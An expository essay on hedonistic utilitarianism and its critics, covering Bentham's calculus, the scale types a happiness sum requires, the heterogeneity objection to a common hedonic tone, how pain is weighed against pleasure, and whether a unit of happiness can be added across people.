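# Happiness Utilitarianism and Its Critics: Whether Happiness Can Be Added Up, and Whether Virtue, Progress or Integrity Matter Too

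## What happiness utilitarianism claims, and the steps it depends on

Happiness utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would produce a larger total of happiness minus suffering, with everyone's happiness and suffering counting equally. Philosophers usually call it classical or hedonistic utilitarianism ("hedonistic" comes from the Greek word for pleasure). The English jurist and reformer Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) gave the theory its first systematic secular form, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it later in the nineteenth century.

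"Happiness" here means any experience that feels good, from the taste of a meal to the satisfaction of solving a problem, and "suffering" means any experience that feels bad. An experience is a conscious state as it feels from the inside, and philosophers call the way it feels a quale (plural qualia). The hedonic tone of an experience is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels.

The theory combines claims that a person could accept or reject one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* counts eleven of them, most of which are logically independent of one another. Five are enough to follow most of the debate:

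1. Only its consequences make an act right or wrong. Breaking a promise is wrong because of what happens to people afterwards, and the fact that someone promised has no weight of its own.
2. Only happiness has intrinsic value, that is, value in itself and not for what it leads to, and only suffering is bad in itself. Money, freedom and knowledge matter as means.
3. A given amount of happiness counts the same whoever feels it. Bentham included animals, on the ground that they can suffer.
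4. The value of an outcome is the sum of the happiness in it, less the suffering. Philosophers call this combining of different people's gains and losses aggregation. Mill and Sidgwick took the summing for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, and it was the economist John Harsanyi who later argued for it.
5. The largest total wins, and anything less is wrong. Two present-day defenders accept this down to the choice of dessert. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek grant that a person who knowingly orders the sorbet she likes less, when nobody else gains by it, does something wrong, though "not very wrong, of course".

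### Bentham's calculation

In chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham set out how to work out the value of "a lot of pleasure or pain". He named seven circumstances that make it greater or less:

- intensity
- duration
- certainty or uncertainty
- propinquity or remoteness, meaning how soon it will come
- fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
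- purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- extent, the number of people it reaches

The procedure starts with a single person. One adds up the pleasures the act gives that person, both immediate and later, does the same for the pains, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. One then repeats this for everyone the act affects, adds up the good and bad balances separately, and takes the difference between the two totals.

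Only three of the seven circumstances enter the final sum. Bentham himself set aside fecundity and purity, writing that they are strictly properties of the act and not of the pleasure. The later pleasures and pains are already counted separately, so adding a bonus to the first pleasure for its fecundity would count them twice.

A person who does not know what will happen multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives (100 expected lives), which is better by this method than a 50% chance of saving 150 (75 expected lives). Once the outcome is known, the probabilities no longer enter the calculation. Philosophers have argued over whether rightness depends on the actual or the expected total. The textbook answers that each determines a different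 sense of "right", one for judging what happened and one for guiding choice.

Bentham listed propinquity, or nearness in time, among the things that change a pleasure's value to a person, and he pointed out that people pay less for an estate they will inherit later. The modern theory departs from Bentham here, because it counts happiness equally whenever it occurs. Nearness can matter only indirectly, since distant pleasures are often less certain. That leaves intensity, duration and the number of people.

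Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole procedure before each decision. He offered it as a model that real judgments could follow more or less closely. Later utilitarians distinguish the standard for whether an act is right from the method people should use to decide what to do, and they mostly recommend deciding by ordinary rules such as honesty. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares this to golf, where physical laws govern the ball's flight but golfers don't have to calculate forces before a shot.

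### The sum, with an example

In modern notation the total is

T = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt

where hᵢ(t) is the hedonic tone of person i's experience at time t, above zero when the experience is pleasant, below zero when it is unpleasant. The integral adds up that tone over time for one person, and Σ adds the results across people. "Person" here includes any being that can feel pleasure or pain.

The formula needs one number for each person at each moment, but a person may be tasting, hearing and worrying at once. In *Narrow hedonism*, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (2007) gets a single number by assigning the tone to the whole of a person's experience at a time. He calls this the person's hedonic level and offers it as an answer to critics who object that different pleasures have nothing in common.

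Suppose a warden can use a village hall for either a two-hour concert or a two-hour film, and the choice will affect three people. Ann loves the band, Ben mildly prefers films, and Carla hates the noise. Assume for now that each person's hedonic tone can meaningfully be given a number, and that it stays constant for the two hours.

| | Concert, tone | Concert, over 2 hours | Film, tone | Film, over 2 hours |
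|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +5 | +10 | +1 | +2 |
| Ben | +1 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Carla | −2 | −4 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Total | | +8 | | +7 |

The warden ought to put on the concert. Two of the three would be happier with the film, and one of those two will have a bad evening, but Ann gains 8 from the concert while Ben and Carla together lose 7. The old slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", is misleading because the right choice can leave a majority worse off, and how the happiness is spread makes no difference to the total. Bentham used the slogan in 1776 and in later life replaced it with "the greatest happiness principle".

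### What kind of scale the sum needs

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. His example, in the table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, the distances are meaningful too, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Penn State's *Interval and Ratio Levels* explains that zero on either temperature scale doesn't mean an absence of temperature. On a ratio scale, such as length, only the unit is arbitrary, so "twice as much" makes sense.

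If hedonic tone were merely ordinal, the warden in the village hall example could replace Ann's +5 with +3, since it would still be the highest number in the table. The concert would then total 4 and the film 7, so the film would win although nobody's feelings had changed. An interval scale rules out that replacement. It still lets the warden move the zero, but if every tone goes up by 1, both totals rise by 6 and the concert still wins, 14 to 13.

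That works only because the same people exist for the same time under both options. If one option would create a new person whose whole life has a tone of +1, the choice of zero matters. If the zero moves up by 2, that life becomes −1, so creating the person raises the total on the first scale and lowers it on the second. Happiness utilitarians count the happiness of people whom an act brings into existence, so they need a ratio scale, with its zero at experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

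They also need one unit for everybody. If Ann's numbers are in a unit half the size of the others', the warden has to halve them, and the film wins by 6 to 3.

### Comparable, commensurable, fungible

Two things are comparable if one is better than the other or they are equally good. Someone may be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without knowing by how much. In *Introduction*, her opening essay to a volume on the subject, the philosopher Ruth Chang points out that one alternative can be better than another without being better "by 2.34 units". She adds that things must be compared in some respect. For example, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift. For a happiness utilitarian, that respect is always the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience.

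Two things are commensurable if their values can be expressed as amounts on one scale. For example, a tenant choosing between two flats can add bus fares to the rent of the farther one and find that it still costs forty dollars a month less than the nearer one. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves "incommensurable" for pairs in which neither thing is better and the two are not equally good.

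Something is fungible if an equal amount can replace it without loss, as one ten-dollar bill can replace another. Commensurable things need not be fungible. A jeweller may put the same price on a widow's wedding ring and a new one, but the widow would still refuse to swap them.

The formula above requires commensurability, because its terms can be added only if they are amounts. Chang thinks that utilitarians could rely on comparability alone, and she is right about theories that merely rank whole outcomes. The formula also implies fungibility, since two outcomes with equal totals are equally good no matter whose experiences, or which experiences, make them up.

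### Utils, economists' utility and other utilitarianisms

A util is a supposed unit of happiness, which Tännsjö calls a "hedon". Money cannot serve as the unit because, as Bentham saw, each extra pound adds less happiness than the one before. The same sum therefore usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.

The "utility" of modern economics is a number that represents a person's choices, and it doesn't measure happiness alone. The standard way to derive it, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. Suppose Ben can choose between a pleasant evening worth 4 units of happiness and a gamble with an even chance of an evening worth 10 or one worth 0. The gamble offers 5 on average, but Ben is cautious and takes the sure thing. An economist who sets the utility of the worst evening at 0 and the best at 1 must then give the sure evening at least 0.5, even though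 it has only 0.4 times the happiness of the best. The number therefore reflects both how happy Ben would be and how he feels about risk.

Tännsjö (2015), in *Utilitarianism or Prioritarianism?*, avoids this measure for a related reason. Prioritarianism is the view that a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is. If choice-based numbers already included extra weight for the badly off, nobody could tell a plain sum of happiness from a weighted one. For the same reason, he wants happiness to be a purely factual matter, and he thinks Sidgwick made a mistake in defining pleasure as desirable feeling.

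Some utilitarians also add up what is good, but they don't count only happiness. Preference utilitarians count satisfied preferences, so if a novelist wants people to read her after her death and they do, that counts, though she feels nothing. But some preferences rest on mistakes, as when a man wants to drink the acid in front of him because he thinks it is beer. Preference utilitarians usually answer by counting only informed preferences. Other utilitarians are value pluralists, who hold that more than one kind of thing has intrinsic value. Some think friendship, knowledge or achievement make a life better in themselves, alongside happiness. G. E. Moore's "ideal" utilitarianism includes beauty and truth among the things that have intrinsic value.

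Objections to summing apply to all these theories. The broader theories avoid the objections to counting happiness alone, but, as Tännsjö notes, it is even harder to compare amounts of well-being between people when well-being includes friendship and virtue.

### Why the view attracts people, and who defends it

Someone who has just burned a hand needs no argument that the pain is bad in itself, apart from anything it prevents. Extending this claim to everyone's pain requires impartiality, which Sidgwick described as taking "the point of view of the universe", from which no one's good matters more than anyone else's. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, once argued by analogy that since most people agree that the timing of a pain doesn't affect how bad it is, it shouldn't matter who has the pain either. He later judged that the argument had some force but did not settle the question.

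Singer and de Lazari-Radek took the title of their 2014 book, *The Point of View of the Universe*, from Sidgwick. Bart Schultz, reviewing it, thought it might be the most significant defence of the theory since the nineteenth century. Their main argument is that natural selection would favour people who care about themselves, their kin and those who return favours, so our finding such partiality obvious is weak evidence that it is correct. Selection would not favour concern for distant strangers, so they argue that belief in universal benevolence more probably comes from reason.

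Roger Crisp replied that evolution would not produce pure egoism either, because it favours sacrifice for one's relatives. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that looking after oneself normally helps to pass on one's genes, while helping strangers normally does not. They call their argument persuasive but not decisive. Even if it succeeds, it supports only impartiality, and they say that the principle of benevolence leaves open what is good.

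Happiness utilitarianism also holds that there is always at least one right act, because any two totals of happiness can be compared. Some pluralists, by contrast, accept that certain conflicts have no solution. The utilitarian claim depends on measuring pleasure and pain on a single scale. A hedonist has to justify doing so, because pleasure is not simply the absence of pain, and people sometimes feel both at once.

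Tännsjö gives the shortest case for the theory. He argues that happiness is all that matters, that one more unit of it matters the same wherever it occurs, and that settling for a smaller total wastes happiness. He admits that this rationale and the doctrine are the same claim in different words. He answers the complaint that nobody experiences the total by saying that nobody needs to, and that no one experiences the sum of the happiness in their own life at any one time either.

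Tännsjö's argument against giving extra weight to suffering is more substantial. In his example, a patient will die at once without treatment. With treatment he will live one more year, including some painful therapy, and his happiness minus his suffering over that year will be +100. If the bad moments get enough extra weight, the total becomes −1, which implies that saving him was a mistake even though the year was well worth living for him. Prioritarians could apply their weights to whole lives instead, but then a mild headache in a life that has gone slightly badly throughout might take precedence over another person's agony. Tännsjö concedes that he too feels drawn to help the worse sufferer even when this somewhat lowers total happiness, but he thinks the feeling weakens once someone says exactly how much happiness to give up.

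### Where critics attack

Critics dispute these steps in turn:

1. All pleasures and pains have a place on one scale.
2. The scale has a unit that is the same for everyone, so that one person's happiness can be added to another's.
3. People can measure happiness well enough for the sum to guide a choice.
4. Enough small pleasures or pains outweigh any great one.
5. An equal amount of happiness makes good any loss, even when the experience is of another kind or belongs to another person.
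6. Nothing but experience is good in itself. Against this some philosophers set virtue and others progress. Integrity, a person's faithfulness to his or her own deepest commitments, can be a further rival goal, and it is also the ground of an objection to judging acts by their outcomes alone.

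## Whether all pleasures and pains lie on one scale

The formula for total happiness assigns a number to the hedonic tone of every experience, from a hot bath to the news that a friend has recovered. Many philosophers doubt that such different experiences share any tone for the numbers to measure. This is called the heterogeneity objection, and it goes back at least to Plato's dialogue *Philebus*. There, Socrates says that a fool takes pleasure in his foolish opinions and a wise man in his wisdom, and that only a fool would call the two pleasures alike.

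Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, collects the modern versions. Derek Parfit's examples run from quenching a strong thirst and hearing music to working out a hard problem, reading a tragedy and learning that a son or daughter is happy, and he found no distinctive quality in all of them. Fred Feldman contrasted the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day. Pains differ just as much. Christine Korsgaard asks what nausea, migraine and pinpricks have in common "that makes us call them all pains". The argument runs as follows:

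1. Pleasures lie on one scale only if they share a feature that comes in degrees.
2. That feature must be a way of feeling, since happiness utilitarians value pleasures for how they feel.
3. Pleasures share no way of feeling.
4. Therefore pleasures do not lie on one scale.

The heterogeneity objection is that pleasures share no feature for "greater" to refer to. This goes deeper than the complaint that people often can't tell which of two pleasures is greater. Klocksiem (2009), in *On the Measurability of Pleasure and Pain*, discusses that complaint using the example of reading *Slaughterhouse-Five* and having a back massage. The example leaves out how intense each pleasure is and how long it lasts. Following W. D. Ross, he answers that nobody can tell from a vague description which of two objects is heavier either, yet both have a mass. People can easily tell when the difference is large,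 as between the pain of a hangnail and that of a stab in the stomach.

### Pleasures as experiences people want

The only common quality Henry Sidgwick could find in all pleasures was their relation to desire. He defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it at least implicitly takes to be desirable. Chris Heathwood's later definition, which Moen quotes, says that a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given moment if and only if the person having it wants it to be occurring at that moment for its own sake. Korsgaard treats pain in a similar way, as a sensation that people are inclined to fight. On these views, pleasures can feel completely different from one another, because they are united by how people respond to them.

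This view restores a single scale, because desires have strengths. A drink of water gives more pleasure than a novel if the drinker, while drinking, wants that experience more strongly than the reader wants the experience of reading. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* lists two further attractions. The opposite of wanting something to happen is wanting it not to happen, whereas it is hard to see how one mere feeling could be the opposite of another. And if pleasure were only a feeling, one could imagine a person who was indifferent to it, and it would be strange to insist that it made this person better off.

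The view that "pleasant" just means "wanted" has trouble explaining why people want pleasant experiences. Moen gives the example of pancakes. People seem to want them because they taste pleasant, but on this view "I want pancakes because they are pleasant" amounts to "I want pancakes because I want them". Someone could answer that they want pancakes for their sweetness, but that leaves the question of why they want sweetness.

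Heathwood's definition allows a partial reply. He agrees that people often want a thing because they expect it to give them pleasure, but the desire in his definition is the one a person has for a taste while tasting it. So "I ordered pancakes because I expected to enjoy them" means that I expected to want the taste once I had it, which isn't empty. The reply doesn't cover the desire a person has while eating, though. Someone who is eating and wants the taste to continue would normally explain this by saying that it tastes good.

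Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life so that he could keep thinking clearly. If a pain is only as great as a person's overall wish to be rid of it, this implies that Freud was hardly in pain. Simmons (1986), in *The Quantification of 'Happiness' in Utilitarianism*, discusses Richard Brandt's revision of this view, which counts only the urge that the feeling itself produces. On that version Freud was in pain, because he had the urge even though other aims outweighed it. Simmons thinks the revision still fails. A toothache that did not hurt would be a different feeling, so the hurting belongs to the feeling itself. The wish for the toothache to stop is a separate mental state, and even if it reliably accompanies the toothache, it is logically possible to have the toothache without the wish. The hurting therefore can't consist in the wish.

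Newer work challenges all attitude theories, which define pleasure by a favourable attitude such as wanting or liking. Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, ask whether the attitude has a feel. If it doesn't, a person's pleasures and pains could apparently be swapped without changing how anything felt. If it does, then pleasures have a feel in common, and the main objection to defining pleasure as a feeling fails. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of his 2025 book, adds that many philosophers confuse desires that involve feeling with goals. A person can have the goal of finishing a tax return without enjoying any of it, so a definition of pleasure in terms of desire must refer to desires that involve feeling. If pleasure is already part of such desires, the definition is circular.

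*Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (2025) points to pleasant moods and blissful states of meditation. An attitude always has an object, but these states don't seem to be about anything. This counts most against views such as Klocksiem's, which hold that pleasure is an attitude towards a fact, like the fact that one's team has won. Heathwood could answer that the object is the bliss itself, which the meditator wants to continue.

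### A separate feeling of pleasure

As Moen reads Bentham, the pleasures of wealth, skill, power and piety involve different experiences, but each experience produces a further one, the pleasure itself, which always has the same quality and varies only in amount. Moen compares this to a thermometer, which registers the effects of sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes on a single scale. On this view, the heterogeneity objection is mistaken because pleasures do share a feeling, which critics have overlooked by attending to the experiences that accompany it.

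Stuart Rachels argues that if this view were right, someone who jams a finger would feel a neutral sensation in the finger and, separately, a general drop in hedonic level. But people report only a pain in the finger. Karl Duncker made a similar point about wine. The wine and the drinking of it cause the pleasure, but the taste doesn't, because the pleasure consists in the taste. William Alston added that a separate feeling of pleasure ought to distract people from whatever they are enjoying, but the more people enjoy an activity, the more closely they tend to attend to it.

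Moen suggests eating a chocolate bar while pinching a finger. If the pinch is mild, one feels pleasure and pain at the same time in different places, which a single measure of feeling could not show. This is also a problem for Tännsjö's proposal to give each person one hedonic level at each moment. If the pleasure and pain really are separate, someone has to decide how much of one offsets how much of the other before there is a single number to enter in the formula. Moen concedes that Bentham's view fits pleasures better than pains, since one can have a pain in the index finger but not, as a rule, a pleasure in it.

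Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, defends a view related to Bentham's, that every pleasant experience contains a distinctive kind of feeling as a part. Because the feeling is inside the experience, the jammed finger is less of a problem for this view, but critics can still object that they look for this common part and don't find it. Cheong (2026) replied in a conference talk that these critics assume a person could isolate a quality shared by all pleasures, as one can pick out the salt in a soup, and that this would follow only if pleasantness were much like a sensation.

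### Pleasantness as a dimension

C. D. Broad proposed in 1930 that pleasantness is a quality of experiences that always have other qualities too. He wrote that there is no special class of mental events called pleasures, and that looking for one is like dividing human beings into men, women and blondes. Shelly Kagan later compared pleasantness to loudness, which is now the standard comparison. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's song sound very different, but each has a volume. Loudness isn't a kind of sound, or a part of a sound that could occur alone. Moen develops this view as "dimensionalism", on which pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a dimension along which experiences can vary.

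If Moen is right, Parfit's list of pleasures is no longer evidence against a common scale, just as a list of very different sounds is not evidence against a common scale of volume. The jammed finger is no longer a problem, because the feeling in the finger is itself unpleasant. The chocolate is no longer a problem either, because two experiences at the same time can have different tones. People can want pancakes for their pleasantness. Coffee tastes bad to most children and good to many adults, although the flavour seems to be the same, and Moen explains this by saying that the flavour stays the same while its hedonic tone changes. There may be limits to such changes, and he doubts that the sensation of being burned could ever feel good.

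The weak point of Moen's view is the evidence for it. Anyone can turn down a radio and hear the same tune more quietly. People can vary a few pleasures in a similar way, such as that of drinking coffee, but not the pleasure of reading a tragedy. A person who doesn't notice a shared dimension of pleasantness therefore has little reason to believe in one except Moen's claim that it explains the other cases well. Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, thinks that neither introspection nor science gives clear evidence against a shared feeling, but he suggests that if there is none, there are several hedonic tones. Walicki (2026), in *Pleasantness of a Different Kind*, argues for several kinds of pleasantness, drawing on research into complex emotions.

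That fallback may be good philosophy of mind, but it would be a serious problem for happiness utilitarians, who need there to be only one tone. If quenching a thirst and knowing that one's child is happy have different tones, each tone might have its own scale, and nobody could add the two pleasures without a conversion rate. Mill's doctrine of higher and lower pleasures would then be much easier to state.

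Others combine a feeling with a response to it. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* proposes that pleasant experiences are those that dispose people to want them because of how they feel. On this view, people could want pancakes for how they taste without all pleasures having to feel alike. In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) argue instead that pleasant and unpleasant states have the content of commands, not evaluations. Both proposals give pleasures something in common, but neither by itself shows that one pleasure can be twice as great as another. For example, one command can be more urgent than another without being twice as urgent.

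### An ordering or amounts

Moen quickly infers that pleasures and pains are commensurable from the claim that they lie on one dimension. Dimensions, he writes, by their nature exist in terms of more and less and so allow one to compare amounts. But minerals can also be more or less hard, and the usual hardness scale only ranks them. As the village hall example showed, a ranking is not enough to calculate a sum.

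Franz Brentano thought it absurd to suppose that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied by 127 or by 1,077, would exactly equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. Klocksiem takes a milder doubt from John Hall. Everyone agrees that five aching teeth hurt more than two, but on this view it makes no sense to ask whether curing one tooth brings more relief to a man with two bad teeth than to a man with five. Pains could then be ranked, like places in a race, but the differences between them could not be compared.

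Klocksiem's reply is an argument from trade-offs, which he develops from earlier versions by Hastings Rashdall, Richard Brandt and James Griffin:

1. For any episode of pleasure, there could be a less intense but longer episode that contains the same amount of pleasure, and another that contains more. The same is true of pain.
2. If so, then intensity comes in amounts, because duration does and the two can make up for each other.
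3. Therefore pleasure and pain come in amounts.

One might object that a six-hour baseball game is not twice as enjoyable as a three-hour one. Klocksiem answers that the spectators get bored, so the intensity of their pleasure falls, whereas the comparison was meant to hold intensity fixed. He got far more intense pleasure from watching the Boston pitcher Jon Lester complete a no-hitter (a game in which the opposing team gets no hits) than from a diving catch in the fourth inning. He is sure that his pleasure in the catch would have had to last quite a bit longer to match it, but he can't say how much longer. He compares this to weighing an object on a balance with friction in the pivot. The reading is imprecise, but nobody concludes that the object has no exact mass.

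The comparison with mass assumes some of what it is meant to support, since people have independent reasons to believe in mass. Klocksiem also points out that he can make fine distinctions, such as enjoying a sip of sweet tea slightly more than a sip of diet cola. This shows that his ranking is detailed, but not that there are distances between the places in it. The argument depends entirely on its first premise, and a sceptic will say that a person who is indifferent between a short thrill and a long mild pleasure has revealed a preference, not discovered that the two contain equal amounts of pleasure. Klocksiem draws his conclusion only tentatively. How such trade-offs might be turned into a unit is a separate question.

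Simmons has another method, which starts from loudness. One sound can be three times as loud as another, and he thinks every experience can be magnified in the same way. To compare pains of different types, he imagines steadily increasing one type of pain until a person who cares only about avoiding pain presses a button to stop it. He calls that level the minimally objectionable intensity and counts all pains at this level as equal. On this view, a headache at three times that intensity hurts as much as grief at three times its own minimally objectionable intensity.

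This method would give amounts if it worked, but it has two weak points. First, people would press the button at different levels, and Simmons uses the level of whoever is making the moral decision, so two utilitarians with the same facts could reach different totals. Second, he has to equate how painful a feeling is with how intense it is. Brandt mentioned surgery that seemed to leave patients' pain sensations unchanged while making them much less unpleasant, and Simmons can only say that such reports are not literally true. Soland, in *Pain Intensities*, summarises a 2026 account that explains the felt intensity of pain by its salience, or how much it stands out. This would explain how strong a pain seems but leave open how bad it feels.

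### Pleasure against pain

The formula assumes that pleasures and pains come in amounts. It also treats a pain as a negative amount of the same thing, as an accountant treats a debt as negative money. Loudness is not a useful comparison here, because it starts at silence and runs in only one direction. Moen admits that the scale of pleasure and pain is unusual in extending on both sides of zero, and he finds it unclear how an experience at zero differs from one that isn't on the scale at all.

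Klocksiem discusses a similar puzzle about where zero lies. Some philosophers put it at unconsciousness or death. Klocksiem compares pleasure with belief: someone who has never considered a claim doesn't think it 50% likely, and in the same way a dead person has no attitude rather than a neutral one. His example of true neutrality is his own reaction to the Philadelphia Athletics winning the 1911 World Series. An hour of dreamless sleep and an hour of perfect indifference both add nothing to the sum, so the difference hardly matters when adding up happiness.

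The size of pains relative to pleasures does matter. Let P be the total of pleasure in an outcome, S the total of suffering, and w the exchange rate between them, so that

T = P − wS

The ordinary formula sets w, the weight on suffering, at 1. In the village hall example, the concert produced 12 units of pleasure and 4 of suffering, and the film produced 7 of pleasure and no suffering. With w at 1, the concert wins by 8 to 7. At 1.25 the two are level, and at 1.5 the film wins by 7 to 6. Klocksiem's trade-offs do not settle the value of w, because they exchange pleasures only for longer pleasures and pains only for longer pains.

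Simmons denies that there is any fixed rate at which pleasure offsets pain. He pairs a pleasure just strong enough to be worth having with a pain just strong enough to be worth stopping. A person who cares only about pleasure and pain should be indifferent between having both and having neither. If the two were opposite amounts of one quantity, they would still cancel out when magnified by the same very large factor, but most people would rather feel nothing than have ecstasy together with agony. Simmons then considers fixed rates other than 1. Any such rate would require some pleasure to be as much worth having as the worst imaginable pain is worth avoiding, and he thinks it very unlikely that such a pleasure exists. He therefore splits utilitarianism into a positive part concerned with pleasure and a negative part concerned with suffering, and counts the two separately.

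The first half of the argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. The amount of pleasure needed to offset each unit of pain could rise with the pain's intensity, so that a mild pain cancels a mild pleasure but agony takes many units of pleasure for each unit of pain. The second half depends on comparing a pain with a single pleasure of the same length. A happiness utilitarian will instead offer a longer pleasure, or pleasures for more people, and whether enough of them could ever outweigh agony is a separate dispute.

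Karl Popper, whom Vinding quotes in an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, objected that the utilitarian formula assumes a continuous scale from pleasure to pain. Others accept that the two can be compared and argue only that pain weighs more. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, illustrates the symmetrical view with a song worth +10 and a stubbed toe worth −10, which cancel out. He argues instead that a pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* (2025) argues that pain has bad short-term effects besides being bad in itself, because it drives people to solve a problem while distracting them from solving it. A happiness utilitarian can accept this without changing w, the weight given to pain, if the distraction reduces happiness, because the theory already counts an experience's effects.

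Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, gives a reason to doubt the desire theory's explanation of why pleasure and pain are opposites. He describes two violinists at a party who both prefer that the guests listen. One is a beginner who expects to be ignored, so an audience would be very good for her and she would hardly mind not having one. The other takes attention for granted, so an audience would make little difference to her but being ignored would be very bad. A single preference with a plus or minus sign can't describe both women, so Pallies distinguishes being disposed to take pleasure in something from being disposed to take displeasure in its absence. He is writing about what makes things other than pleasure good or bad for people, but the case also shows that the strength of a preference doesn't reveal how much of it comes from pleasure and how much from pain.

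All these arguments about weight assume that we can tell when a pleasure and a pain are equal. If "equal" means that a person would be barely willing to accept the pain for the sake of the pleasure, then w is 1 by definition, and the claim that pain counts for more than an equal pleasure is contradictory. If it means equal in felt intensity, the value of w remains open, and facts about how things feel don't settle it. John Rawls made this point about Petrarch's remark that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain, which he said relies on a standard more basic than either pleasure or pain. The first meaning also conflicts with Tännsjö's wish to make happiness a purely factual matter, because the size of a pain would depend on what someone judged worth accepting. And if Simmons is right that there is no rate at all, the warden can't use a total to choose between a concert with more pleasure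 and more suffering and a film with less of both.

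## Whether there is a unit of happiness that can be added across people

Klocksiem's trade-offs between intensity and duration suggest that one person's pleasures come in amounts, but they don't supply a unit. Economists and philosophers have developed a method for deriving numbers from such trade-offs. Given some assumptions, it works for one person, but it has problems when there are two or more.

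### Building a scale for one person

In 1879 the economist Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, defined total happiness much as Bentham's modern followers do, by adding up degrees of pleasure over time and over everyone who feels them. He later imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that would plot a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would be the person's quantity of happiness. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) and *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) show how comparisons between episodes could partly replace this instrument.

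Skyrms and Narens consider episodes of a fixed length, such as an hour, and adapt von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for gambles by replacing probabilities with shares of time. Suppose Ann's experiences range from boredom, scored 0, to a thrilling concert, scored 1. If an hour in a warm bath is exactly as good for her as 15 minutes of the concert and 45 minutes of boredom, the bath scores 0.25. If an hour of sitting calmly is as good as 6 minutes of the concert and 54 of boredom, calm scores 0.1. This is only an interval scale, because boredom was set at zero for convenience.

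The next step is to let the length vary. When Ann joins two episodes end to end, their values add, just as the lengths of two rods do when laid end to end. An episode of no duration adds nothing to an episode of value v, so its own value z satisfies v + z = v, which makes z zero. A feeling has zero intensity if any stretch of it is worth the same as this empty episode.

Suppose twenty more minutes of calm would make Ann's evening neither better nor worse, but twenty more minutes of boredom would make it worse. Then calm is the true zero, and all her scores drop by 0.1. Boredom is now −0.1, calm 0, the bath 0.15 and the concert 0.9. The concert is six times as pleasant as the bath, so ten minutes of it are worth an hour in the bath. This ratio would be the same if she had started from different reference points. But −1, 0, 1.5 and 9 fit her comparisons equally well. Her comparisons therefore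 give a ratio scale, which fixes the zero and every ratio but not the unit.

Kahneman and colleagues start from reports of how a person feels at each moment. They impose three main conditions on the total for an episode:

1. Adding a neutral stretch doesn't change the total.
2. Improving the feeling at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

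They proved that, given a technical assumption of continuity, these conditions hold if and only if the totals rank episodes by

∫ v(x(t)) dt

where x(t) is the reported feeling at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and equals 0 for a neutral feeling. Apart from its unit, there is only one such v. The reports themselves only need to put feelings in the right order and identify the neutral one. A patient might rate a mild pain 3 and a sharp pain 6 although a minute of the sharp pain is as bad as ten minutes of the mild one. The function v corrects for this, because it reflects how the pains trade off against time.

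The third condition seems open to obvious counterexamples. Someone who played tennis all morning may prefer a book to a strenuous walk in the afternoon, while someone who sat at a computer may prefer the walk. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the condition is about feelings, not activities, and that the moment-by-moment reports already include the tennis's effect on how pleasant the walk is. Skyrms and Narens say the same about serving dessert before the main course, which changes the pleasure of both. The reply is fair, but it makes the condition hard to test, because nobody can reorder a person's feelings without altering the feelings themselves.

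The method also requires that Ann can compare any two episodes, which Skyrms and Narens admit is psychologically questionable. It also does not answer the objection to Klocksiem that such trade-offs reveal only preferences. But if her comparisons track amounts of pleasure, they are enough to assign numbers to those amounts.

### Adding Peter's happiness to Paul's

An arbitrary unit does no harm in measuring length, because anyone can put two rods side by side and measure both in the same unit. Nobody can put two people's pleasures side by side in this way, so Skyrms and Narens treat the choice of unit as arbitrary for each person separately. In their example, Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 from A and 3 from B. Peter's numbers would describe him equally well if they were all multiplied by 100.

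| | A | B | A, with Peter × 100 | B, with Peter × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 5 | 4 | 500 | 400 |
| Paul | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 7 | 7 | 502 | 403 |
| Product | 10 | 12 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

With the original numbers the sums tie, and with the new ones A wins easily. If Paul's numbers went up a hundredfold instead, B would win by 304 to 205. The product for B is always 1.2 times the product for A, because a change of unit multiplies both products by the same factor. In measurement theory, a claim is meaningful only if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Skyrms and Narens conclude that, by this test, it is meaningful to rank outcomes by the product of people's happiness but not by the sum. Robert Nozick's "utility monster" gets far more happiness out of resources than anyone else. That comparison also requires a common unit, so on their account it makes no sense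 either.

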